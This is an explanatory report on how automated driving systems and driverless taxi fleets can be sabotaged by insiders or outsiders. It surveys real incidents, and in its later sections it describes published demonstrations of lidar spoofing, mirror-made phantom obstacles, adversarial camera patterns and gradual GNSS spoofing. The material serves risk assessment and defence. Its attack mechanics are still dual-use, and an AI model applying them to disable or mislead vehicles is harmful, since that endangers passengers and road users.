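# Sabotage of automated driving systems by insiders and outsiders: how it could happen and how the risk is assessed

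## What is sabotage of an automated driving system?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together do all the driving of a vehicle within stated conditions. Sabotage of an ADS is a deliberate act meant to disable the system, degrade it or make it unsafe. The saboteur could be an outsider, acting near the vehicle or over a network, or an insider whose job gives them access to the vehicle, its software or its operation. Mistakes can have the same effect, and the difference may not matter much at the time to the people in and around the vehicle.

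Driverless taxis have made sabotage of automated driving systems a practical concern. Waymo alone had 3,000 vehicles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

### One trip and the parts it depends on

Hours before a driverless taxi picks up a passenger, staff at a depot charge, clean, inspect and repair the cars. SAE International, an engineers' association, supplies much of the field's vocabulary. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) groups this work under "fleet operations", along with checking that each vehicle is ready, switching on its automated driving system before it goes out, authorising trips and dealing with emergencies. Many people have therefore handled the car or its settings before the passenger sees it.

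The order goes to the back end, meaning the operator's or manufacturer's servers that exchange data, commands and updates with vehicles. The back end picks a car and sends it the pick-up point over a mobile network.

The car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and sometimes microphones, and a satellite receiver gives it position and time. The onboard computer uses these readings to build a picture of the street and decide where to go next. It sends its decisions to the electronic control units, small computers that work the steering, the brakes and the motor. An internal network carries messages between these parts, so a false message can do as much harm as blinding a camera.

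Much of the service is outside the car. In *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues drew up a reference plan of such a service for the French research project PRISSMA. The plan places four of the five main components outside the vehicle, namely the positioning satellites, the roadside equipment, the central station for traffic and remote control, and the developers' premises, where staff gather training data, build the driving models and store updates. Not every taxi service uses all of them. Vehicles receive new software from the developers' store through an over-the-air (OTA) update (software or settings sent by wireless link) or from a technician who installs it at a workshop.

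When the taxi meets a street that firefighters have closed off in an unusual way, it asks for remote assistance from staff who advise a driverless vehicle from a distance, usually without steering it directly. The term is common, but what these staff can do varies. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven operators about this. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, replied for Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, that its specialists can only offer information and advice, that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely, and that the design prevents anyone from steering, braking or accelerating remotely. Waymo's letter to the senator described a similar arrangement, except for a tool, never used outside training, that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph.

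Tesla gives its operators more control. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, lock and unlock the doors, reboot systems and change the destination. As a last resort they can take direct control, starting at no more than 2 mph and going up to 10 mph, according to Tesla's letter. So the harm someone could do by misusing an assistance account depends a good deal on which company's account it is.

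### Levels, operating conditions and the safe stop

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the human does all the driving. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, but the driver must supervise constantly. Only features at Level 3 and above count as automated driving systems (ADS), because they perform the entire real-time driving task. Level 3 still needs a person who is ready to take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system handles its own failures but operates only in certain places and conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such limits. According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, the levels describe features rather than vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable at any moment.

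Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the limits on when and where a feature is meant to function. For a driverless taxi, which is a Level 4 service, the domain might be a mapped part of one city, in most weather, up to a certain speed.

When the taxi leaves its domain, or something important breaks, it must try to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Under this definition, the car may stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or drive back to the depot, depending on what has failed and where. If the failure disables the ADS itself, another function of the vehicle should bring it to a controlled stop along its path.

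A stop of this kind lowers the risk without removing it, and sabotage can undermine the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standards body UL (2023) gives an example in its standard 4600, on the safety of autonomous products. A developer excludes snow from the operating conditions, but snow may still fall without warning during a trip. The developer argues that the car can then stop in its lane, and that unexpected snow is rare enough in that city for the extra risk to be tolerable. This argument is fair for weather, but it fails against a person who can cause the stop at will, on a motorway or in front of a fire station, because the stops need no longer be rare.

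### What the missing driver used to do

A driver may notice that the brakes feel soft or that the car is heading for the wrong street, and can do something about it. At Level 2, this is the driver's job. At Level 3, the system must keep driving for at least several seconds after it signals for help, so that somebody can take over. In driverless operation, nobody on board is responsible for noticing problems or taking over. A passenger may well notice that something is wrong, but can do little beyond calling for help.

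Waymo's remote assistance agents do not watch its cars continuously; they respond when a car requests help. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any one time, or one for every 43 vehicles in the fleet, including parked ones. If interference kept the ADS from detecting a problem, nothing would prompt the car to request help. Senator Markey's office concluded from its inquiry that remote assistance needs far more rigorous safeguards when a vehicle has no safety driver than when a human backup is at the wheel.

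A human driver is an imperfect safeguard against sabotage. Drivers get tired and look at their phones, and even an attentive one would miss plenty of interference. SAE International notes that designers of a Level 4 system may choose to bar occupants from taking over, because an unprepared person who grabs the controls can cause a crash. Removing the driver also removes someone who could make a mistake or mean harm. But the operator then needs another way to notice interference, such as sensors that check one another and software that checks its own commands.

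### Sabotage, insiders and external attackers

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose definitions many security departments start from, defines sabotage in *Defining Insider Threats* as deliberate action to harm an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure. Its examples include deleting code, damaging equipment and failing to comply with maintenance procedures. By this definition, a technician who deliberately skips a sensor's calibration has sabotaged the car just as much as one who breaks the sensor, but leaves much less evidence.

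An insider is a person or organisation with legitimate access to the system, its code, its data or its operation. Insiders include contractors and suppliers as well as employees. For example, about half of Waymo's assistance agents work in the Philippines, where vendor companies oversee them under Waymo's direct supervision. An external attacker starts without legitimate access and must either gain it or attack from the road or the network. Passengers are a borderline case, but paying for a ride does not give them legitimate access to the system, so a passenger who breaks a camera counts as an external attacker.

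Sabotage strictly implies intent. When people speak of "accidental sabotage", they can only mean an error that has the effect a saboteur would have wanted. "Accidental equivalent" is a clearer name for this, and the standard example is a faulty update that strands a fleet. The error may also be an omission. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US association, defines the unintentional insider threat as harm through "action or inaction without malicious intent".

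Errors and sabotage are worth studying together because the car responds to a command in the same way whether someone sent it by mistake or on purpose. A check that stops a bad file will often stop it regardless of the writer's intent. UL's standard likewise asks developers to consider both "accidental and malicious physical acts" by maintainers, cargo handlers, occupants and passers-by. But unlike someone who makes a mistake, a saboteur can choose the worst moment and evade the checks.

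Most cases can be sorted by whether the person had legitimate access and whether they meant to do harm. The examples in the grid are invented.

| | Deliberate | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | A depot technician who has just lost a promotion loosens the sensor mounts on six cars before the night shift. | An engineer sends settings meant for two test cars to the whole fleet, and the cars will not start. |
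| **External** | A stranger sprays paint over the cameras of a taxi waiting at a red light. | A road crew digs through the cable that serves a remote assistance centre. |

Real cases do not always fit a single category. For example, an employee might open a convincing message and so let an attacker into the update store. UN Regulation No. 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, covers this case in the threat list that Cassou-Mounat and colleagues reproduce. The entry describes an innocent owner, operator or maintenance engineer who is tricked into loading malicious software or enabling an attack, and the regulation classes it as an unintended human action. That label fits the employee, but the attacker intended the whole event, so it is better classed as sabotage by an external attacker who used an insider's access. Such tricks are a current concern. CISA revised its guide to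 insider threats on 9 September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

A supplier can be coerced into sabotage. For example, a government might order a company that makes a communications unit to build in a hidden way of switching it off. The company's engineers know what they are doing, so the act is deliberate and they are insiders, even though they are unwilling and the purpose is the government's. Looking for grudges among the staff would not help much in such a case.

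A former employee whose login still works is an insider under CISA's definition, which covers anyone who "has or had" authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. The definition also covers a former engineer whose accounts the company has closed. For protecting a fleet, it seems more useful to count former employees as insiders only if their logins still work, because the others have to break in like any outsider, although they have a much better idea of where to look.

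### What does not count

Security writers usually distinguish sabotage from other insider offences. The overview *Malicious Insider Threats* lists it beside theft of intellectual property, fraud, espionage and targeted violence, and CISA makes a similar division. An engineer who copies lidar designs for a rival harms the employer but doesn't change how the cars drive. The categories can overlap, however, because theft can make sabotage possible. The UN list includes the compromise of a software provider's cryptographic keys, the secret codes a vehicle uses to check that an update is genuine, because anyone who holds them could make a false update pass that check.

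Joyriding is not sabotage either, if the person only wants a ride. Whether an act is sabotage depends on what the person meant to do to the system, not on how serious their motive was. Someone who puts an object on the bonnet as a joke, knowing that the car will then not move, commits a very minor act of sabotage because they meant to disable the car.

Ordinary defects are harder to separate from sabotage. Some, such as a radar that wears out or a driving model that never learned to recognise a certain kind of trailer, arise without anyone changing a working system. A bug introduced by a software update is also a defect, but someone sent the update, and it reached the vehicle by the route a saboteur would choose. It makes sense to count the bug as an accidental equivalent of sabotage and to treat the worn radar as a maintenance problem.

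### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about sabotage varies widely in strength. The strongest is a recorded incident, which is an event that affected real vehicles or a real operator and that a company, court, regulator or journalist documented. The term means only that the event took place, so the outage that stopped driverless taxis in Wuhan is a recorded incident whether or not anyone intended it.

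In a demonstration, researchers deliberately interfere with a system, usually in a laboratory or on a closed track, and publish what they did. Demonstrations are often better documented than real incidents, but they are weaker evidence in one way. A good one shows that the interference works on that equipment under those conditions, but it doesn't show whether the same interference would work on a moving taxi with other sensors, or whether anyone would try it.

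The weakest evidence is the expert scenario, an attack that specialists judge plausible but that nobody has carried out or shown to work. Threat lists contain many of these. The PRISSMA table lists dozens of data items and functions, with the same entries for nearly all of them, such as "privilege escalation" (gaining more rights on a computer than one should have) and "arbitrary code execution" (making it run software of the attacker's choosing). The table is useful as a checklist but provides almost no evidence about which attacks to expect.

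Operators' assurances fit none of these grades. Aurora's statement that neither its staff nor outsiders can drive its trucks remotely describes a design and may be accurate, but it is not a test result. The companies also control much of the record. Senator Markey asked each of them for any crash, disengagement or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined to answer, citing commercial confidentiality. Aurora repeated that its specialists do not operate the trucks, without giving a number or saying that there had been no such incidents. A short list of recorded incidents is therefore weak evidence that few have occurred.

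## How does an insider differ from an outside attacker?

An outside attacker must first gain access, or at least get close to a vehicle. An insider already has a badge, a login or a place in the supply chain because the company needs them to have it. Much of the security around a driverless taxi service is meant to keep strangers out, so it does little against someone the operator has deliberately let in.

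The table below compares insiders and outside attackers in general terms. It is based on how automated driving services work rather than on incident counts, and individual cases may be quite different.

| | External attacker | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Must break in, steal a login, trick someone or work from the street | Has some from the start, though often to only one part of the service |
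| **Knowledge** | Pieces it together from public documents, purchased parts and trial and error | Knows the real system, including its weak spots and the alarms that everyone ignores |
| **Time** | Risks discovery with every extra day inside a network | Can prepare for months during ordinary work |
| **Ability to hide** | Stands out, if anyone is looking | Does things that resemble the job, and may be able to alter the logs |
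| **Vehicles within reach** | Usually one at a time from the road, possibly all of them from the back end | A few at a depot, possibly all of them from the update system |
| **Exposure to punishment** | May be anonymous or live in another country | Works for people who know their name and which account they use |

The only disadvantage insiders usually have is a greater risk of punishment. In *United States v. Shahulhameed* (2015), for example, Toyota traced an attack that had disabled several of its servers to a company laptop and the defendant's user account. An independent investigator and the FBI confirmed this, and a jury convicted him. Someone working from abroad through other people's machines would have been much harder to identify. But the prospect of prison often doesn't deter angry people, because they don't stop to think about it.

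### The barriers that are left

To put a harmful update on every car in a fleet, an outsider has to get into the company's network, find the systems that build and store updates, learn how they work, and then get the file approved, signed and sent. A developer on the update team already has access to these systems and knows how they work. The remaining barriers are mostly other people, such as a colleague who reviews the change and a separate team that controls the release, along with the tests that new software must pass and any limits built into the vehicle.

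If an insider's change has gone through the normal process, the cryptographic signature on the update won't stop it, because the file did come from the manufacturer and the car will accept it.

An insider's job determines how many barriers they have already passed. A depot technician can touch the sensors of every car that comes in but probably can't alter the driving software. A remote assistance agent is in contact with cars on the road but can do only what the system's design allows, which is far more at Tesla than at Aurora. An engineer who controls releases may be able to reach the whole fleet at once. A cleaner is also an insider, but has about as much access as a stranger with a key to the depot. An outsider who has got into the back end could do more harm than most of the staff, so insiders are not always more dangerous than outsiders.

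### Kinds of insider

A malicious insider acts on their own behalf, often out of anger at the employer. A recruited insider acts on behalf of someone else, for money or out of loyalty to a cause. A coerced insider acts under a threat, which may be to their family or, for a supplier, to the business.

Angry, recruited and coerced employees call for different defences. A manager who monitors morale may notice an angry employee but has little reason to notice a contented one who has taken a bribe. Recruitment and coercion both begin with an approach from outside, and the employee may be the only person in the company who knows about it, so the company's best chance is that the employee reports it. A confidential way to report matters more for someone under threat, who has more reason to keep quiet than someone who has turned down a bribe.

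Some insiders cause harm without meaning to, either through carelessness, such as skipping a check or sending a file to the wrong group of cars, or because an attacker has tricked them into doing what looks like normal work. Training helps with both up to a point, but requiring a second person's approval probably helps more.

Former staff become outsiders when the company closes their accounts, but unlike most outsiders, they remember shared passwords and their colleagues' habits, and some set up a way to regain access before they left.

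### What CERT found about sabotage

CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, began a joint study of insiders with the US Secret Service in 2002. The researchers gathered about 150 incidents that took place in critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002, and examined the 49 that involved IT sabotage. In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) looked for common patterns in the 30 sabotage cases with detailed enough files.

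Of the 49 saboteurs, 86 per cent held technical positions, and 90 per cent had received administrator rights or other privileged access when they joined. Losses ranged from $500 to tens of millions of dollars, and three-quarters of the organisations suffered some disruption to their operations.

In 92 per cent of the 49 cases, the insider attacked after a problem at work such as a dismissal, demotion, transfer or dispute with the employer, and 84 per cent wanted revenge. By the time of the attack, 59 per cent were former employees and 57 per cent had no authorised access. CERT's figures for "insiders" therefore include many people who would count here as external attackers with inside knowledge.

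Many of these insiders got in through access that the employer had forgotten or had never known about. Moore and colleagues describe how this can happen without anyone planning it. A manager gives a developer the administrator password during a busy period, nobody records this, and the manager later leaves. When the company dismisses the developer, it closes the accounts on its list but misses the administrator account. Dawn Cappelli of CERT told PropertyCasualty360 (2005) that some organisations neglect to disable access at all, while others try but overlook a single gap, which the insider then finds.

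There were usually warning signs. In the smaller set of 30 cases, 97 per cent of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or colleague, for example through quarrels, absences or a sudden drop in performance. In 87 per cent of cases, the insider had taken technical steps beforehand that the organisation failed to detect, such as setting up a secret account or failing to make backups. Weak access controls played a part in 93 per cent. One weakness was that insiders could release code into live systems without anyone else checking it, which is probably the study's most important finding for an ADS developer.

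Moore and colleagues warn that their comparison of cases cannot support confident generalisation to other cases. The sample contains only incidents that came to light, and it has no comparison group of employees who did nothing wrong. The 97 per cent is the share of known saboteurs who had worried a colleague, not the share of worrying colleagues who go on to commit sabotage. That second share is surely tiny, since quarrels and lateness are common in any large workplace. The list of warning signs also includes panic attacks and seizure disorders, and a company that treated these as grounds for suspicion would mostly be harassing people who are ill.

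The cases are also old, and all of them involve computer systems. A depot technician can loosen a sensor mount without administrator rights, so the typical vehicle saboteur may be quite different from the typical saboteur in CERT's cases. The timing seems more likely to apply to vehicles too, because it depends on how people react to losing a job.

### An immobiliser, a kill switch and a bribe

The cases from here on show what insiders and former insiders have done, or what others have asked them to do, at companies whose systems have something in common with those of a taxi fleet. None of these cases was an attack on an automated driving system.

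The case closest in effect took place at Texas Auto Center, a used-car dealership in Austin. It fitted cars with a device that could block the starter and sound the horn if a buyer fell behind on payments. In February 2010 it laid off Omar Ramos-Lopez, aged 20, and within a week customers began having trouble with their cars, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Disgruntled hacker remotely disables 100 cars*. More than 100 customers found that their cars would not start or that the horns would not stop. Some missed work and had to pay for tow trucks, Carlton (2010) reported for the Associated Press in *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*.

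The dealership had closed Ramos-Lopez's account when he left, but police said he used a former colleague's password. According to an account quoted in *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (Schneier, 2010), the intruder first looked up particular customers by name, then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and started working through it in alphabetical order. Meanwhile, the dealership thought the cars had mechanical problems, although staff had already noticed someone tampering with their business records. F&I Magazine reported that after the dealership called the device's supplier, the supplier changed every password and provided a list of actions to reverse the commands.

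These reports show that somebody disabled the cars, but they describe only an arrest, so Ramos-Lopez's guilt remains an allegation. They also show that such an attack can take little skill, since the intruder used the dealership's own web-based system to send commands that the devices were built to carry out. The harm was limited because a blocked starter affects only a car that is already parked, whereas a driverless taxi could receive a command to stop in the middle of traffic.

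Ramos-Lopez may not fit CERT's picture of the vengeful ex-employee. A controller at the dealership told Carlton that he hadn't seemed unusually upset about losing his job and probably thought of what he did as a harmless prank. If so, paying attention to his mood wouldn't have helped, but changing the passwords he might have known would have.

Davis Lu left code behind in his employer's systems, so he did not need a way back in. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* sets out the evidence against him but does not name the employer. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing Cleveland.com, identifies it as the power management company Eaton. Lu had worked there as a software developer since 2007. In 2018 a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and system access, and he began to sabotage the company's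 systems. By August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers and prevented people from logging in.

He had also written a "kill switch" that would lock out all users if his name disappeared from the company's directory. On 9 September 2019 the company disabled his credentials, which triggered the switch and affected thousands of users around the world. (According to the department's release, the company had dismissed him that day, but Tom's Hardware quotes the department as saying he had been put on leave.) The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

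Since a jury heard the evidence, this case is much better established than the one in Austin. Moore and colleagues give the usual advice, that a company should disable all of an employee's access before telling them about a dismissal. This would have thwarted many of the people in their sample, but in Lu's case, closing the account triggered the code. Disabling access doesn't remove code that is already in place, so the chance to stop Lu came earlier, when he added it. In a separate review of its cases that involved programming, CERT lists concealment among the purposes for which insiders write such code, so code reviewers may have to look for changes that their author has tried to disguise.

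Cutting Lu's access in 2018 may not have been a mistake, since fewer rights should limit the damage a person can do. But Lu also lost responsibilities at the time, and the sabotage followed. An employer who reduces someone's role therefore has good reason to check that person's recent work at the same time.

In the third case, an outsider tried to buy an insider's access. In August 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian national, travelled repeatedly from California to Nevada to meet an employee of a large company. He offered the employee money to put malware on the company's network. He and his associates planned to copy data and threaten to publish it unless the company paid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, confirmed that Tesla was the target.

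Prosecutors first put the offer at $1 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, and the judge later put it at $500,000. Either sum suggests how much an outsider may value a way past a company's barriers, though a criminal may not pay what he promises. The employee reported the approach to Tesla, which contacted the FBI. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 10 months, most of which he had already served, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*. The judge acknowledged that the network had not been compromised.

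The guilty plea establishes that outsiders have tried to recruit staff at a company that makes cars with automated features. Prosecutors described a plan to steal data for ransom and did not mention interfering with vehicles. The case can't show how often such offers succeed, because an employee who accepts one doesn't report it. Court documents mention at least one other failed attempt, at an unnamed company.

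### Do safety engineers neglect insiders?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that tries to keep faults in electronic systems from hurting people. Its practitioners ask how often a part will fail and what happens when it does, and they allow for honest mistakes by the people who build and maintain the system. This approach is poorly suited to a hostile insider, who can disable a part and its backup together, even though the engineer's calculation may treat the two failures as independent.

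Dickie and Meeks (2017), in *Waking up to The Insider as a Safety-Critical Threat*, argue that functional safety rarely considers insiders and that many organisations leave them out of risk management entirely. They want engineers to assess the insider threat formally as part of normal practice, and propose a method for doing so. They call their paper a "thought-piece", so it is better read as informed criticism than as a measurement of what companies do.

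For automated vehicles the complaint is weaker than it was in 2017, because UL's standard and the UN's threat list both cover some of the harm that insiders can do. But mentioning that harm in a standard doesn't ensure that a safety team will work out what its own release engineer could do. The underlying argument also seems right: a safety case that relies on two independent safeguards is wrong if one employee can switch off both.

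The usual worry about acting on this argument is that safety depends on staff reporting problems, and people who feel under suspicion report less. For example, a technician might realise on the way home that she forgot to calibrate a lidar. She may be the only person who knows, and to others her mistake would look exactly like sabotage. If she expects the security department to interview her, she may say nothing and hope that the car is all right.

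CERT's work partly supports both sides. Moore and colleagues found that punishing bad behaviour can deepen some employees' grievances and lead them to behave worse. They suggest offering help, such as counselling, at the first signs of trouble. But they also describe a "trust trap", in which managers who trust their staff let routine checks lapse, so they find fewer problems and take this as proof that their trust was justified. They acknowledge that their case files contain almost no evidence on which countermeasures work, so their advice on both points is expert opinion.

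### Saboteur or whistleblower?

Martin Tripp's dispute with Tesla shows how easy it is to confuse the two roles. Tesla hired him in October 2017 as a process technician at its battery factory in Nevada. He came to believe that his assembly line was producing far too much scrap. He argued with coworkers about it, complained to his managers, and wrote to Musk twice and got at least one reply. Tesla disciplined him several times over conflicts with colleagues.

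In May 2018, two days after a formal reprimand, Tripp emailed reporters. He alleged that Tesla was hiding the amount of scrap, that it was further from its production target than Musk had claimed, and that faster manufacturing had created safety problems such as smoking batteries. He then passed internal data to Business Insider, which published two critical articles. Tesla's investigators traced the articles back to him using the audit logs of the factory's computer system.

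Musk told all employees that an unnamed colleague had carried out "extensive and damaging sabotage". Tesla dismissed Tripp and sued him, accusing him in its *Complaint* (2018) of hacking confidential information and passing it on. Tripp said he was a whistleblower and countersued for defamation.

In *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada sided with Tesla on the word "sabotage", holding that Musk's email was substantially true or, at most, too exaggerated to count as defamation. She noted that even Tripp had argued that sabotage could mean any act that tends to hamper. But she rejected Tesla's claim that he had caused it to lose about $167 million in market value, because the share price had recovered within a day.

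The parties settled that November. Tripp agreed to pay $400,000 and did not contest the claim that he had violated trade secret law, according to *Ex-Worker To Pay $400K To End Tesla 'Saboteur' Feud* (Chiem, 2020). He also acknowledged that an investor betting against Tesla's shares had funded his counterclaims, which Stempel also reported. The settlement forbids him to discuss his employment at Tesla.

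Tripp admitted to copying data, running his own database queries to produce charts, and giving the results to a reporter, none of which is sabotage by the definition used here. Musk had also accused him of changing the factory system's code. The judge, who was looking only at the gist of the email, called that "perhaps not precisely true" and did not find that Tripp had damaged anything. She also did not decide whether he was right about the scrap or the batteries. The case establishes a leak of confidential information, and it shows that an employer may use "sabotage" for conduct that leaves every machine working as before.

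At a company that runs driverless cars, an engineer who collects evidence of a safety problem may export a lot of data and look at records outside their usual work, much as a thief or a saboteur would. The audit logs that help to catch a saboteur will therefore also help to find the source of an embarrassing article. Staff know this, and some may conclude from Tripp's experience that it is safer to keep a concern to themselves. Others may conclude that they should report it through a protected channel instead of sending company data to the press.

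Two years after Tripp's dismissal, an employee at the same factory reported Kriuchkov's offer, so the affair hadn't silenced everyone. But reporting a stranger who offers a bribe is much easier than reporting one's own mistake or a manager's shortcut, and a company needs to hear about all three.

Some controls avoid much of this difficulty because they apply to everyone. If a second engineer must approve every release, nobody needs to suspect the first. The approval gives little protection if the second engineer signs without looking, or if one person can use both accounts. Monitoring individual employees for signs of disloyalty is harder to justify because it produces false alarms, and it is more likely to discourage the reports the company needs.

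## How can sensors and vehicle hardware be sabotaged?

Strangers on the street carried out most of the attacks on driverless taxis reported in the press, and hardly any of the attacks took technical skill. In 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of taxis that the company Cruise then ran in San Francisco, to protest against the taxis' arrival. In February 2024 skaters set fire to a Waymo taxi in the city's Chinatown. That September, groups of vandals spray-painted three Waymos in an hour and a half, including one with a passenger and a dog in the front seat, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo robotaxi vandalism spree filmed by gang on cellphones* (2024).

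In July 2026 a man climbed onto the roof of a Waymo at a busy junction in Los Angeles and began tearing out parts. The car stayed in place and held up traffic until police detained him, according to La Opinión's *Hombre vandaliza taxi autónomo de Waymo en Los Ángeles* (2026). The year before, people had reportedly set several Waymos on fire during unrest in the city (International Business Times Australia, *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*).

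In Denver, one man has attacked Waymo robotaxis about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. He blocks a taxi with his Toyota Corolla or with cones, then throws eggs at it. According to the police report, as described in Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, he used the cones "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". If that is right, he is a saboteur in the strict sense, unlike someone who sprays graffiti on a door and may not intend to stop the car. The district attorney's office said it did not believe he had committed a crime, because there was no damage, though it was still gathering evidence. Waymo disagrees because it has had to take the cars out of service and pay for cleaning.

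A slashed tyre would disable any car, but a cone or a person standing by the bumper disables a driverless taxi only because of the rules that determine when it may move.

### Six minutes in San Francisco

In January 2026 Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding home in a Waymo when a man crossed in front of it, turned back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. Erin Griffith, who reported the attack for The New York Times, noted that a taxi driver would have driven away.

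The Waymo stopped because its software does not let it move when a person is too close, and the attacker stayed close. The passengers phoned Waymo's support line, where staff said they would not direct the car away while someone was standing next to it. The software also prevented the passengers from taking the wheel, and getting out meant facing the man. After about six minutes, bystanders began to cheer him on. This distracted him, and he wandered far enough away for the car to drive off. A police report supported Fulop's account.

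There have been other attacks besides the one Waymo called a "rare occurrence". In 2024 a man effectively disabled a stopped driverless car with passengers inside by trying to cover its sensors. In May 2026 two vandals shattered the windscreen of a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson, who sat inside for about 10 minutes, unable to sound the horn or get customer service to move the car, according to SFist's *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (2026).

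Waymo told Fulop's group that they would be safe with the doors locked, which is good advice unless someone breaks a window. Five men on e-bikes surrounded another passenger in Los Angeles. He told Griffith that he had felt safer than he would have with a driver, who might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Fulop wants Waymo to intervene when someone threatens its riders.

It is hard to see how Waymo could safely let its cars push past attackers. The rule that a car stops for a person in its way also protects a drunk who leans on the car and a child who runs back for a ball. To make an exception for attackers, software or a remote agent watching through cameras would have to tell them apart from everyone else. If agents could order a car to push past a person, an insider could also do much more harm by misusing an agent's account. Letting passengers sound the horn would be a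 smaller change with little of this risk.

Researchers have described the same weakness in the software that plans a car's movements. *Beyond Crash* (2026) cites work on "semantic denial-of-service", in which conditions that look harmless force a cautious planner to stay stopped. The attackers in San Francisco and Denver kept cars stopped without any knowledge of the software.

### How a false input becomes a wrong decision

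Deceiving a vehicle's sensors takes more skill than standing in its way, and most of the evidence for such attacks comes from demonstrations. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception, the stage of the driving software that recognises objects. They point out in *SoK* that each later stage, including planning and control, relies on the one before it. An error in perception can therefore cause an emergency stop even when every later stage works correctly.

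For cameras, the perception software is usually a neural network that draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence score. An attacker can try to change the label or shift the box by putting a pattern somewhere in the scene. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the pattern is on a car that the attacker controls. It shifts the box that the victim's software draws around that car, so the software concludes that the car is cutting in, and the victim brakes. The attacker never breaks into the victim's system, but needs either full knowledge of its perception model or a similar model to practise on. (Someone who can tamper with the model during training doesn't need a pattern that works on an honest one.)

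A lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a false pulse reaches the sensor through the same channel as a real one, so the sensor registers it as a real return. With enough false pulses, an attacker can make the lidar detect a nonexistent object or miss a real one.

An attacker can create a phantom obstacle with mirrors instead of a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), six mirrors produced a phantom vehicle, and the test vehicle's planner consistently braked for it. At one angle the phantom appeared only in the last few metres, so the vehicle stopped abruptly, which risks a rear-end collision. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), a reflected phantom stopped the vehicle in every attack run, and a following car, modelled with a reaction time of 1.75 seconds, rear-ended it each time. With the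 proposed defence switched on, the vehicle never stopped for the phantom.

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the timing of signals from several satellites. A spoofer broadcasts counterfeit signals that make the receiver calculate a false position. The attacker often needs to know the vehicle's location, route and destination, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026). Software can easily reject a sudden jump of 100 metres, but a slow drift is harder to catch because each reading looks plausible by itself. If the false position drifts to the left, a car that steers to correct it will move to the right.

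Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tried to detect such drifts by comparing the movement implied by the satellite readings with the movement measured on board. On two of the three parts of a real-world dataset they tested, their method had F1 scores of 0.95 and 0.98, the best of the models they compared. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. These are good results on recorded data, but a live attacker can adapt. If the false track matches both the car's actual motion and the road network, this kind of comparison may not reveal much.

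Many vehicles also estimate their position by matching lidar scans to a map, which should limit the harm from a false satellite signal, but this estimate can also be attacked. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) showed that false laser pulses could mislead a lidar-equipped robot about its position during a long drive, though it did not demonstrate the attack on a taxi.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

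Until recently, lidar spoofing had been tested only on targets that stood still or moved at no more than 5 km/h, with the attacker at most 15 metres away. These limits left room to doubt that it would work outside a laboratory. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested it at road speed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2025.

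Researchers built a roadside device that finds the lidar on an approaching car, keeps a laser aimed at it and overwrites its readings. On a private test road, a human driver took a car with a roof-mounted lidar past the device at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. A pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane. The attack began when the car was about 110 metres from the device. To measure its success, the researchers checked whether detection software could still find the pedestrian in the lidar data over the last 70 metres of the car's approach to the pedestrian.

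At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the Livox Horizon, a modern lidar, in every measurement beyond 30 metres and in 96 per cent of those between 20 and 30 metres. The braking distance at that speed is about 20 metres, not counting reaction time, so a car that relied on this lidar alone could have detected the person too late.

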